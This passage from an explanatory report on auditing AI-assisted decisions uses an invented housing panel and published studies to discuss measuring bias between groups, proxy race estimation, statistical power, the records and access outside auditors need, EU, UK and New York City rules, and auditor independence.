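The housing office can compare the advised panel with the AI alone and report that the panel cut the gap from 24 points to 15. A critic can compare the advised panel with the panel working without advice and report that the advice widened the gap from 6 points to 15. Both are correct, but only the critic's comparison measures the effect of the advice, since the office's measures the effect of having people check it.

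With the advice, wrong refusals fell by 14 in group A and rose by 4 in group B, so nearly half of the widening in the critic's figure comes from group A doing better. An auditor should report both changes, because a reader who sees only the gap may overestimate the harm to group B.

Pre-advice positions also can't show what would have happened to the families if the panel had acted on them instead, because only the final decision takes effect. Withholding the advice at random can show this, since some families then live with decisions that the panel made unaided.

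*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial of this kind in US child protection, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and for a random set of families they could consult an algorithm's risk score. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases came with the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income were about half as large with the score, but these reductions were not statistically significant.

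The housing office could run the same kind of trial, but it has few cases. If it withheld the advice in a random half of 1,000 cases, each half would contain about 180 eligible people from group A and 40 from group B. The estimated effect of the advice on the gap, 9 points, would have a margin of error of about 21 points. The office would need more than five years of cases to reduce that margin to 9 points.

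Even a precise trial can't establish whether the old way of deciding is an acceptable standard. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, point out that unaided human predictions are biased too, so a flawed algorithm could still reduce the disadvantage that Black defendants face. By the same reasoning, a tool that does no worse than a biased panel has met only a low standard.

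### People and advice in combination

Part of a gap between groups may come from different base rates rather than the decisions, which is why the housing figures count only eligible applicants. For bail, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used the near-random assignment of judges in New York City to estimate the average risk of misconduct by race. They traced two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to the release decisions.

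It is also hard to divide responsibility between the advice and the people who receive it. Kentucky's recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail shows why this may be impossible. The 2024 version of Albright's study compares white and Black defendants.

| Share who get lenient bail | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recommendation | 31.2% | 29.8% | 1.4 points |
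| If judges had followed the recommendation automatically | 94.8% | 91.5% | 3.3 points |
| What judges decided with the recommendation | 46.0% | 36.7% | 9.3 points |

The 9.3-point gap arose from the recommendation and the judges together, because judges responded differently to identical advice. The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants with low or moderate scores and by 9.4 points for Black defendants. Black defendants were still better off than before, so whether the advice harmed them depends on whether harm means a loss or a smaller gain than white defendants received.

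The best remedy is to compare how each decision-maker responds to the same advice for each group. When Albright let the response vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant, so most of it came from differences between judges. Judges whose caseload had 10 percentage points more Black defendants responded to the recommendation by 3.8 points less. Albright tentatively suggests that a recommendation gives judges less political cover in more racially mixed places.

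A review of one judge at a time could therefore find that nearly all of them treat their own white and Black defendants alike, even though the state as a whole does not. This evidence calls for some caution, because the 2025 version of Albright's paper concentrates on the overall effect of recommendations and drops the section on race.

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the use of risk scores at sentencing in Virginia changed racial disparities statewide. But in the courts where the scores seemed to influence judges most, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for other defendants. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more often lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

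Yet judges also used their discretion to protect young people, who score as high risk because of their age. If judges had fully complied with the recommendations, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by 4. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes a similar case in Pennsylvania, where child-welfare call screeners narrowed the racial gap that an algorithm's scores would have produced. An auditor therefore can't assume that human discretion reduces or increases the harm from a biased tool, and may have to report opposite effects for two groups in the same courts.

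### When the recorded outcome is biased

All these comparisons depend on a record of what was right or what happened later. If that record is biased, a harmful system can look accurate.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), a study led by Ziad Obermeyer, examined the best-known case, a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The algorithm predicted each patient's health care costs and used them as a measure of need. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer explains that costs are attractive because many data sets include them and the data need no cleaning.

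An algorithm used to select patients for extra help based its risk scores on predicted health care costs. Because of unequal access to care, less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Checking the predictions against recorded costs would have missed the problem, because the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups.

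The algorithm's developer, Optum, repeated the analysis and got the same results, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Obermeyer's team and the company then found other variables that could measure need, and using them reduced the bias by 84%. Optum nevertheless called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". Albright recounts that the company argued the score was only one of many things clinicians were meant to consider. Her Kentucky results weaken that defence, since judges there also considered other information and the recommendation still changed their decisions.

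The remedy is to use an outcome closer to what matters, preferably one that the deciding body doesn't produce. The algorithm in Grimon and Mills's trial predicted whether the agency would remove a child from home, but they judged the results by hospital records, which the agency doesn't produce. For criminal justice, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust missed court dates more than rearrests, which depend on how much policing an area gets. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission switched its tool from predicting rearrest to reconviction after public complaints about racial profiling, though a reconviction also starts with an arrest.

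When several outcomes are recorded, an auditor can compare them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested a method for doing this on the health-cost problem. A sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data, was enough to identify which of three outcomes (total costs, avoidable costs or active chronic conditions) was least biased.

No method can supply an outcome that nobody recorded. In the housing example, the audit treats the blind review's findings as correct. Suppose the reviewers, like the AI, give too much weight to written tenancy agreements and so overlook 20 eligible people in group B whom the panel refused. The panel then wrongly refused 44 of the group's 100 eligible people, but the audit reports a rate of 30%.

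Better outcome data may not remove bias from the model either. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows that an algorithm can treat nearly identical male and female applicants differently even when it learned from an unbiased outcome. Adding more people from a disadvantaged group to the training data can also backfire. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that wrongly recording even a small share of that group's outcomes can widen the gap between groups in how often a model recognises qualified people.

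### Estimating a gap without knowing the groups

Many organisations don't know which group a person belongs to, and some may not ask. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race but, outside mortgages, generally bars them from collecting applicants' race. Auditors therefore often estimate it from surnames and addresses, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / the sum of the same product over all races

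Suppose there are only two races in the data, and 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 0.3% of all Black residents and 0.1% of all white residents. The estimated chance that the applicant is Black is 0.4 × 0.3 / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1), or 67%. The formula assumes that, within each race, surnames are unrelated to where people live. This assumption often fails, for example when relatives live near each other.

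*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that when an auditor treats such guesses as facts, the groups look more alike than they are, because each guessed group contains some people who belong to another. In the housing example, suppose an auditor guesses correctly for 90% of eligible people in group A and 80% in group B, or 88% overall. The guessed group B then has 100 members, 36 of them from group A. If the wrong guesses are random, the measured gap is about 9 points instead of 15.

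Wrong guesses are seldom random. Suppose the 36 people from group A whom the auditor puts in B live in B's neighbourhoods and, like many of B's members, rent informally, and the panel wrongly refused 11 of them. The 16 people from group B whom the auditor puts in A live elsewhere, and the panel wrongly refused only one of them. The measured gap is now 21 points, although the auditor's guesses are just as accurate as before. Research on US mortgages, which Xin and colleagues review, has found both overestimates and underestimates of the gap. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) cites earlier work showing that accurate guesses don't necessarily give an accurate gap.

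US regulators relied on estimates of borrowers' race in a series of cases against car lenders, starting with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics questioned whether such uncertain estimates could support heavy penalties.

One statistical correction, proposed in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023), uses surnames in a different way and cut the error by up to 84% in a test on North Carolina voters. It assumes that surnames make no difference to average outcomes among people of the same race who live in the same place and are alike in other recorded ways. That assumption fails if housing officers react to foreign-sounding names, which is the kind of behavior an auditor wants to detect.

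Another remedy is to report a range. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) did this for audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which doesn't record taxpayers' race. They estimate that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The difference is 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points, according to Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*. The size of the disparity is uncertain, but even the lowest estimate is large.

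Among people who claim the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, Elzayn and colleagues attribute much of the racial disparity in audits to a policy of prioritizing overclaimed credits over other kinds of underpayment. If the algorithm instead selected tax returns to find the largest total underpayment, with the same number of these claimants audited, a smaller share of the people audited would be Black. The IRS would detect more underpayment, though each audit would cost more.

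A range is less useful when the gap is smaller, because it may include zero. It also can't show which individuals were harmed. The housing office could avoid some of these problems by asking a random sample of applicants which group they belong to and withholding the answers from the panel, although people who distrust the office may decline to answer.

### Small groups and many comparisons

Even if the records of outcomes and groups are correct, chance could explain part of the housing gap. The 95% interval for the 15-point gap runs from about 4 to 26 points, so the true gap could be small or very large. Most of the uncertainty comes from group B, which has only 80 eligible members.

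Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a gap of a given size if it exists. With equal groups, an auditor would need about 120 eligible people in each to have 80% power to detect a gap between rates of 15% and 30%. Group B has only 80 a year, but Group A's 360 make up for most of the shortfall, so a full year of reviewed cases would give roughly 80% power. Detecting a gap half as large would take about three and a half years of cases.

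An auditor who has time to reread only a random quarter of the files would find about 20 eligible people in group B and have roughly a one in three chance of detecting the 15-point gap. Rereading all of group B's files and a sample of group A's would be a much better use of the same effort. Combining data from several housing offices also helps, but averaging can then mask a severe problem in one office.

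A statistically insignificant result for a small group is weak evidence of safety. Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide racial effect in Virginia, but they say this doesn't rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. In Grimon and Mills's trial, Black children made up only 4% of the sample, and the researchers urge more caution about the results for them than for the other groups. In both studies, the results are uncertain for the group that critics of such tools worry about most.

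Splitting the data into more subgroups makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor tests 20 subgroups at the usual 5% level and none of them differs, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^20, if the tests are independent). A vendor can therefore dismiss a real finding as chance, and a critic can publish only the subgroup that stands out.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% for each of the 20. This keeps false alarms rare, but it reduces the power to detect the gap between groups A and B in a year's data from about 80% to about 50%. A less strict alternative limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. It suits a first search for problems better than a lawsuit, because the auditor accepts that some findings will be wrong and checks them on the next year's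 cases.

Publishing the list of groups in advance reduces the number of tests, but the worst-treated subgroup may be one that nobody thought to list, such as the single parents in group B. The 95% interval for their 50% false refusal rate runs from about 33% to 67%, so an auditor who noticed them only after seeing the results should do a follow-up study before treating the figure as established.

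### Moving targets

Collecting several years of cases would solve the problem of small numbers if nothing changed in the meantime. Suppose the vendor updates the housing AI in July. The panel wrongly refused 8 of 40 eligible people in group B before the update and 16 of 40 after it. The annual rate of 30% describes neither period. The increase of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of almost 20 points, so it is hard to tell whether the update caused it.

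The best check on an update is to give the old and new versions the same set of old files. If the new version refuses 14 eligible people whom the old one recommended for a tenancy, and recommends only 2 whom the old one refused, the update almost certainly made the advice harsher. The auditor must still find out how the panel responds to the advice. That response can change without any update, as it did when the influence of Virginia's risk scores faded. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call for more research that tracks overrides over time.

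Some outcomes take years to appear. Pennsylvania's sentencing tool predicts whether someone will be reconvicted within three years of leaving prison. If a judge consults it in 2026 and imposes a two-year sentence, nobody can fully check the prediction until 2031. Auditors can use earlier signs, such as whether a family refused help loses its home within two months, but these miss slower effects on children's schooling or parents' health.

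Errors in past decisions can also go undetected when those decisions become training data. The panel's records list 24 eligible people in group B as refused but don't mark the refusals as mistakes. If a new model learned to refuse the same people, its error rate for them, measured against these records, would be zero. The office can reduce this risk by having independent reviewers decide a random sample of cases each year and testing every new model against their decisions. These reviews cost money and don't cover people who have stopped applying because they expect a refusal.

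Biased training data don't guarantee a harmful result, so harm can't be inferred from the data alone. Grimon and Mills think the historical data used to train their algorithm are probably biased, but their trial suggests that social workers who used it treated low-risk Black children more like other low-risk children.

### Who has to prove it

With so many sources of doubt, the evidence may be inconclusive. The system then stays in use if critics must prove harm, but is withdrawn if the deployer, the body that chose to use the AI, must prove there is none.

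The deployer should arguably bear the burden because it chose the system and controls most of the evidence. Applicants can't withhold advice at random or reread 1,000 files. Optum could repeat Obermeyer's analysis because it had the necessary data, which few patients could have obtained. Some regulators are moving in this direction. Xin and colleagues report that US insurance regulators want insurers to test their models for unfair discrimination, and that Colorado's draft rules and New York's guidance allow insurers to use estimates of race when they lack the actual data.

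Pruss goes further and argues that risk tools use a lot of resources without having shown benefits in practice. Pennsylvania's judges overwhelmingly ignored their new sentencing tool, which one called "a waste of time", and the sentencing commission's first analysis found no effect on sentences. The tool may still have made more work for probation staff and lengthened waits in jail before trial. On this view a deployer should have to demonstrate a benefit, since without one even a small risk isn't justified.

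The opposing argument is that existing practice has seldom met such a standard either. Some US states have held back child-welfare algorithms because of concerns about bias. If the county that Grimon and Mills studied had done the same, children there would apparently have suffered more injuries. Requiring proof before any use would also have prevented the trial that produced this evidence.

A strict burden of proof is hard for either side to meet. Suppose a regulator requires the housing office to show that wrongful refusal rates for groups A and B differ by less than 5 percentage points. Even if the panel wrongly refused exactly 15% of eligible people in both groups, a year's data would leave a margin of error of about 9 points on the difference. The office would need about six years of cases for an 80% chance of passing. A critic who could review only a quarter of the files from one year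 would probably miss a gap of 15 points.

Dividing the burden is more reasonable. The deployer should have to keep the records, test the system before and during use, and publish the smallest gap its tests could have detected. A critic should have to show a disparity large enough to matter, but should not have to prove its cause from records that only the deployer holds. The deployer would then have to explain the disparity or correct it.

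In some cases, the answer remains uncertain even after both sides have done what was required of them. The decision should then depend on how serious the possible harm is and whether it is reversible. A wrong refusal can leave a family homeless, so the housing office could keep using the AI's advice to grant tenancies but withhold its advice to refuse them until the evidence improves. The panel would then have to decide roughly 600 cases a year without the AI's advice, and would need a way to stop members from treating the lack of advice as advice to refuse.

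## What records and access an outside auditor needs

If the deployer has to keep the records, someone has to specify which ones. The measures themselves supply most of the list.

### The minimum record

| What the office records for each case | What fails if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Model version, including its instructions and settings | Comparisons over time, because a change in the AI can look like a change in the panel |
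| The input the AI received | Rerunning old cases, and tracing a wrong answer to bad data |
| The AI's advice and stated confidence | Override rate, switch rate and AI dissent rate; without the confidence, calibration |
| What the deciders saw, and when | Measures of influence, because nobody can show that the advice reached the panel, or in what wording |
| Pre-advice positions | Switch rate, weight of advice and AI dissent rate |
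| Final decision and each member's vote | Override rate, how often lone objectors give way, and whether an AI's vote was decisive |
| Reasons | Checks on how the panel weighed the evidence where there is no agreed right answer |
| Later outcome or independent review | Error rates, and the split between corrective and harmful overrides |
| Group data | Every comparison of harm between groups |

An AI that summarises or mediates needs one more entry, the comments or papers it worked from, since nobody can measure coverage without them.

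A single missing item can make a measure useless. If the housing office logged the advice and the decisions but not the panel's pre-advice positions, an auditor would see 920 decisions that matched the advice and 80 that didn't. The switch rate could be anywhere from 0%, if the panel had agreed with the AI from the start in all 920 cases, to 92%, if it had changed its mind in every one of them.

A model's name alone doesn't identify the version. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, points out that vendors change weights and system prompts after release, and customers change the documents the model searches. The system a regulator inspects may therefore differ from the one running a week later.

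Records of what the deciders saw are easy to overlook. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) suggests that many organisations can show that someone overrode a recommendation, but far fewer can show what information and confidence score that person saw. One reply adds that some of these facts, such as whether the person could still have stopped the decision, are lost unless the software records them at the time. These are practitioners' impressions, not survey results.

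The record also has to be complete. Suppose the office hands over 950 of its 1,000 case records, and they contain 76 overrides. The override rate appears to be 8%, but depending on the 50 missing cases, it could be anywhere from 7.6% to 12.6%. Numbering the cases in sequence would at least reveal the gap. The office could also send the auditor a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that no longer matches if anyone later edits an entry.

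All this takes staff time, and an office may reasonably object to recording a first opinion in every case. It could instead record one in a random sample of 200 of its 1,000 cases. About 30 of those would be disagreements, so the estimated switch rate of 47% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, compared with 8 points for the full record. That is precise enough to distinguish a panel that usually switches from one that rarely does.

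### Levels of access

Published totals give an outside auditor the least information, since they don't show whether an AI advised the panel. Totals by group would let the auditor calculate the ratio of favourable outcomes between groups, but not the error rates.

An auditor who can query the system can send it invented or old applications and read its advice. The auditor can then run matched-pair tests, in which two cases differ in only one trait, such as a name. These answers don't show what the AI advised in real cases or how the panel responded. The auditor also needs proof that the panel uses the same version of the system.

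An auditor can calculate override, switch and dissent rates from logs of real cases. To measure errors and group-level harm, the auditor also needs reviewed outcomes and group data. Access to the model and its documentation can then help explain the results. For instance, the auditor might learn that the vendor trained the AI on the panel's own past refusals.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. It argues that an auditor who can only query a system may miss failures that rare inputs trigger, can't examine its components separately, and learns little about why it fails or how to fix it. Auditors with access to a model's internal workings can search for failures much more efficiently, and can retrain a copy to test for abilities that ordinary queries don't reveal. The paper also calls for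 "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

Suppose the housing AI goes badly wrong on applications from people who rent informally and have recently changed their name, and these make up one application in 1,000. An auditor who sends 500 random applications has a 61% chance of seeing no such case. If the auditor knows from the documentation that the AI matches names across papers, they can test for the problem directly.

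An auditor with full access to the model but no logs couldn't calculate an override rate. Most questions about an AI adviser's role in a decision involve people as well as software, so an auditor who has to choose between the two should usually ask for the logs first. Querying the model may be enough for a narrow question, such as whether the advice changes with an applicant's name.

### Security, trade secrets and privacy

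Vendors have good reasons to limit access, since a copied model is very hard to recover and each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. But auditors seldom need a copy. Casper and colleagues suggest letting them run their tests remotely on the developer's computers, or on site in a secure room, while legally bound to confidentiality. These arrangements reduce the risk but cost more, and a vendor who hosts the tests can see what the auditor is looking for.

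Trade secrets are a weaker reason for refusing a public body's auditor. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled on South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The software's supplier had withheld details of its training data as commercially confidential. The court found that understandable, but held that it didn't relieve the police of their own duty to check for bias by race or sex, which they had failed to do. Before signing a contract, a housing office with the same duty should therefore negotiate the right to inspect, while it still has some bargaining power.

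Privacy matters most for the logs, which contain applicants' incomes, illnesses and family circumstances. The auditor can read them at the office, with names removed, and take away only totals. Even without names, a combination such as six children and a rare illness can identify a family. The auditor also should not publish figures for very small groups. If only one refused applicant in a district is a refugee, an error rate for refugees there reveals that person's result.

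### How members voted

The record also contains information that panel members may want to keep private. If the office published each member's first opinion by name, members might record whatever was safest to defend instead of what they thought before seeing the AI's advice. But if the record is secret, a member who always defers to the AI never has to explain why.

The US Federal Reserve provides some evidence on both effects. In 1993 members of its interest-rate committee learned that the Fed had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed agreed to publish them after five years. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares the discussions before and after. Less experienced members, who had more reason to worry about their reputations, came better prepared but also conformed more. On balance, the paper finds that the better preparation outweighed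 the conformity. The committee members were prominent economists discussing national policy, so the result may not carry over to housing officers.

Central banks also release different parts of their records at different times. The Bank of England publishes each interest-rate committee member's vote with the decision, but holds back the transcript for eight years. A company board could delay releasing its votes on an acquisition until the deal has closed or failed. The delay would protect the negotiation better than it would protect directors who expect to still be on the board when the votes are released.

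Aggregation suits the housing panel better. The auditor would see every member's first opinion and final vote, while the public would see the switch rate and the number of dropped objections for the year. For a panel of five, the office might combine the figures with those of other panels to avoid exposing a frequent dissenter.

Delayed or aggregated records don't help an applicant who has a few weeks to appeal. She has a particularly strong reason to know if the panel meant to accept her until it saw the AI's advice. The office could tell her the panel's collective position before and after the advice without saying how anyone voted. An AI member's votes need less protection because it has no career that disclosure could damage. Samruk-Kazyna could publish SKAI's vote on each item and keep the human directors' votes private, provided SKAI's vote doesn't reveal a confidential deal.

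### What EU law requires, and when

Most of the relevant duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, migration, courts, and eligibility for essential public assistance. A housing AI in an EU country would probably count as high-risk, but an AI board member like SKAI would not, because the list doesn't include running a company.

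The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has been published and the rest are still being developed.

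If a vendor first sells a system before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, the duties don't apply to it, and the vendor can keep selling the same model. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

Once the duties apply, a high-risk system must record events automatically (Article 12), and the deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 26). The Act specifies in detail what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, so a housing office could comply without recording what position its staff held before seeing the system's advice. Six months of reviewed cases would give an auditor only about a 50% chance of detecting the gap between groups A and B, compared with roughly 80% for a full year.

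Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the systems. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Neither vendors nor deployers have to measure how often those people catch an error.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, the risks to them and how humans will oversee the system. The deployer sends the results to a national regulator, and public authorities also enter a summary in an EU database. The 2026 amendments let deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments, which saves work but may encourage copying.

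Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in decisions that significantly affect them (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc notes that it applies only where other EU law, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), doesn't already give this right. The European Commission's *Article 86* places it in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that nobody can use the right until then.

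Regulators will have much better access than other outsiders, such as journalists or tenants' organisations, who have none of the powers described here. National authorities can demand documentation and training data, and source code if other checks prove insufficient. Equality bodies can obtain documents through these authorities. The Commission's AI Office can order access, require a company to preserve data, and appoint independent auditors for the systems it supervises, which are mainly those built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model.

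The amendments also let vendors and deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias if other data isn't enough, though deployers have no duty to look. EU law bars other parties from accessing the data, and the organisation must delete it once it has corrected the bias. On a strict reading, an outside auditor could write the calculation, but the office would have to run it and hand over only the totals. The auditor would then need another way to check that the office had used the right records.

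### The UK's rules on human involvement and inquiry

The UK replaced its main rule on automated decisions with Articles 22A–22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect in February 2026. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. Article 22B restricts such decisions when they rely on sensitive data. For significant solely automated decisions, Article 22C requires the organisation to inform the person, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Article 22D allows ministers to specify what counts as meaningful human involvement.

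These safeguards would not cover a housing panel that reads the files, but they might cover one that approves everything in seconds. Switch rates and planted-error tests would be good evidence of which kind of panel it is, but the articles don't require anyone to produce them.

Administrative law also requires public bodies to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before deciding, which is known as the *Tameside* duty of inquiry. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns that a council that can't explain the source or quality of an AI's key inputs may struggle to defend its decision. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines whether this duty and equality law can also oblige public bodies to collect data on how their decisions work across many cases. The South Wales ruling supports the view that they can, since the police lost for failing to investigate possible bias,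 although nobody had proved that the software was biased.

AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to combat the code* (2025) reports very few legal challenges to automated decisions in the UK over ten years, even though government uses automation widely. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has begun a project on automated decisions in the public sector. According to Mondaq's *AI and public law*, the Commission acknowledges that judicial review may not suit such decisions well. A claimant usually challenges one decision and can't see the records that contain evidence of a pattern.

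### New York City's Local Law 144

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) goes further than the EU or the UK by requiring employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. The summary gives selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, along with the ratio of favourable outcomes, which is each group's rate as a share of the highest group's. If the law applied to the housing panel, the panel would have to publish its rates of 50% and 27% and the ratio of 0.55, but not its error, override or switch rates.

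The published ratio may not describe the employer's own applicants, because the city's rules let a first-time user rely on an audit of other employers' data. The pymetrics study showed how much the choice of data can matter, since combining positions hid the ones where Black applicants fared badly.

The definition in New York City's AI hiring law leaves out many tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes* notes that an employer whose managers play the predominant role in decisions can conclude that it isn't covered. Whether the law applies depends on how much the tool influences decisions, but employers don't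 have to measure that influence.

Wright and colleagues tested compliance soon after enforcement began in July 2023 by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because a missing report may mean the employer ignored its duty, uses no such tool or decided its tool wasn't covered. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above the 0.8 threshold. That could mean the tools were fair, or that employers with worse results found reasons not to publish.

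The city did little to find out, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The city's telephone hotline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls about these tools. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

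If every employer that uses such a tool had to publish either an audit or a signed statement of why the law doesn't apply, a missing audit would be easier to interpret. An inspector could then check the stated reasons against the employer's logs.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Measure that must be published |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: logs and human oversight | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | None about the decisions; most vendors must publish instructions that state the AI's own accuracy |
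| EU AI Act: impact assessment | From 2 December 2027 | None; public authorities publish a summary |
| EU AI Act: explanation (Article 86) | Formally since 2 August 2026, with doubts about its effect | None; the person affected gets an explanation |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | In force | None |
| UK duty of inquiry | In force | None |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | In force | Ratio of favourable outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity |

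Chaturvedi and colleagues found no shared accountability metrics in the research literature either, so legislators had no agreed set to adopt.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

Local Law 144 bars auditors who helped develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, so an auditor who reports bad results may lose the next contract.

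An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this conflict of interest can be serious. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories that hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Emissions are easier to recheck than a judgement about who deserved a tenancy, so the same reform might achieve less in audits of AI advisers.

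EU law partly separates choosing the auditor from paying for the audit. When a system under the AI Office's supervision needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission assigns the work to an approved body, which the vendor pays directly. But among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently need such an assessment, so the vendor of a housing AI would assess its own product. The AI Office can also recover the cost of its enforcement work from a company that broke the rules.

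For the housing office, a regulator could choose the auditor and pay a fixed fee from a levy on every organization that uses such systems. The auditor should serve a fixed term of several years, long enough to follow up on the first findings, and neither the office nor the vendor should be able to end the appointment early. A regulator that approved the system may have its own reasons to avoid bad news, so the auditor needs the right to publish without the regulator's consent.

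## Audit methods and their limits

An audit of the housing panel's 1,000 decisions could follow the eight steps below. The costs are invented, like the panel.

| Step | Working days | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the questions and thresholds | 5 | That the auditor did not pick the tests after seeing the results | Whether these are the right questions |
| Check that the records are complete | 5 | Missing or altered cases | Whether the entries are true |
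| Compute the measures | 3 | How the panel used the advice | Whether the AI or the panel was right |
| Have a blind panel decide 200 cases again | 60 | Error rates, and which overrides were corrective | Facts missing from the files |
| Run matched-pair tests | 5 | Whether a single trait changes the AI's advice | How the panel responds to the advice |
| Insert planted errors | 30 | Whether the panel catches known errors | Why it misses the others |
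| Interview deciders and applicants | 15 | Reasons, workarounds and faulty inputs | How common they are |
| Publish with the office's reply | 10 | Where the office disagrees | Who is right |

The total is 133 working days, or about one hour for each application. Stopping after the third step would reduce the total to 13 days, but the auditor would not know whether any applicant got the wrong decision.

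### Thresholds and records

Before seeing any results, the auditor writes down which findings would count as a problem and gives someone else a dated copy. One threshold might be a gap of at least 10 percentage points in wrongful refusals between groups A and B, with a 95% interval that excludes zero. The panel's gap of 15 points, with an interval from 4 to 26, meets this threshold.

Before an audit can conclude that a system has no meaningful bias, it needs a threshold for how small a gap must be to ignore, because failing to detect a gap doesn't prove that the gap is small. Young and Matthews (2026) distinguish these two conclusions in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They found that a patient's race or sex changed the models' pain ratings by less than one point on a scale from 0 to 10, which they had treated as small enough to ignore. For strong opioids,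 one of their two studies detected no difference but could not rule out a gap of about 20 percentage points.

The auditor should check that the records are complete by starting from a list that the housing office doesn't control. Landlords can confirm how many tenancies began. For refusals, the auditor could take 60 letters at random from a mailing company's records and look for each case in the office's log. If 5% of the cases were missing from the log, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A complete log can still be wrong, for instance if members enter their "first" opinion after reading the AI's advice.

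The override, switch and dissent rates are then quick to compute. A second analyst should recalculate them from the raw records, because using a different denominator can change a rate severalfold.

### Deciding a sample again

The blind re-decision is the most expensive step, because three people each spend about 45 minutes on each of 200 files.

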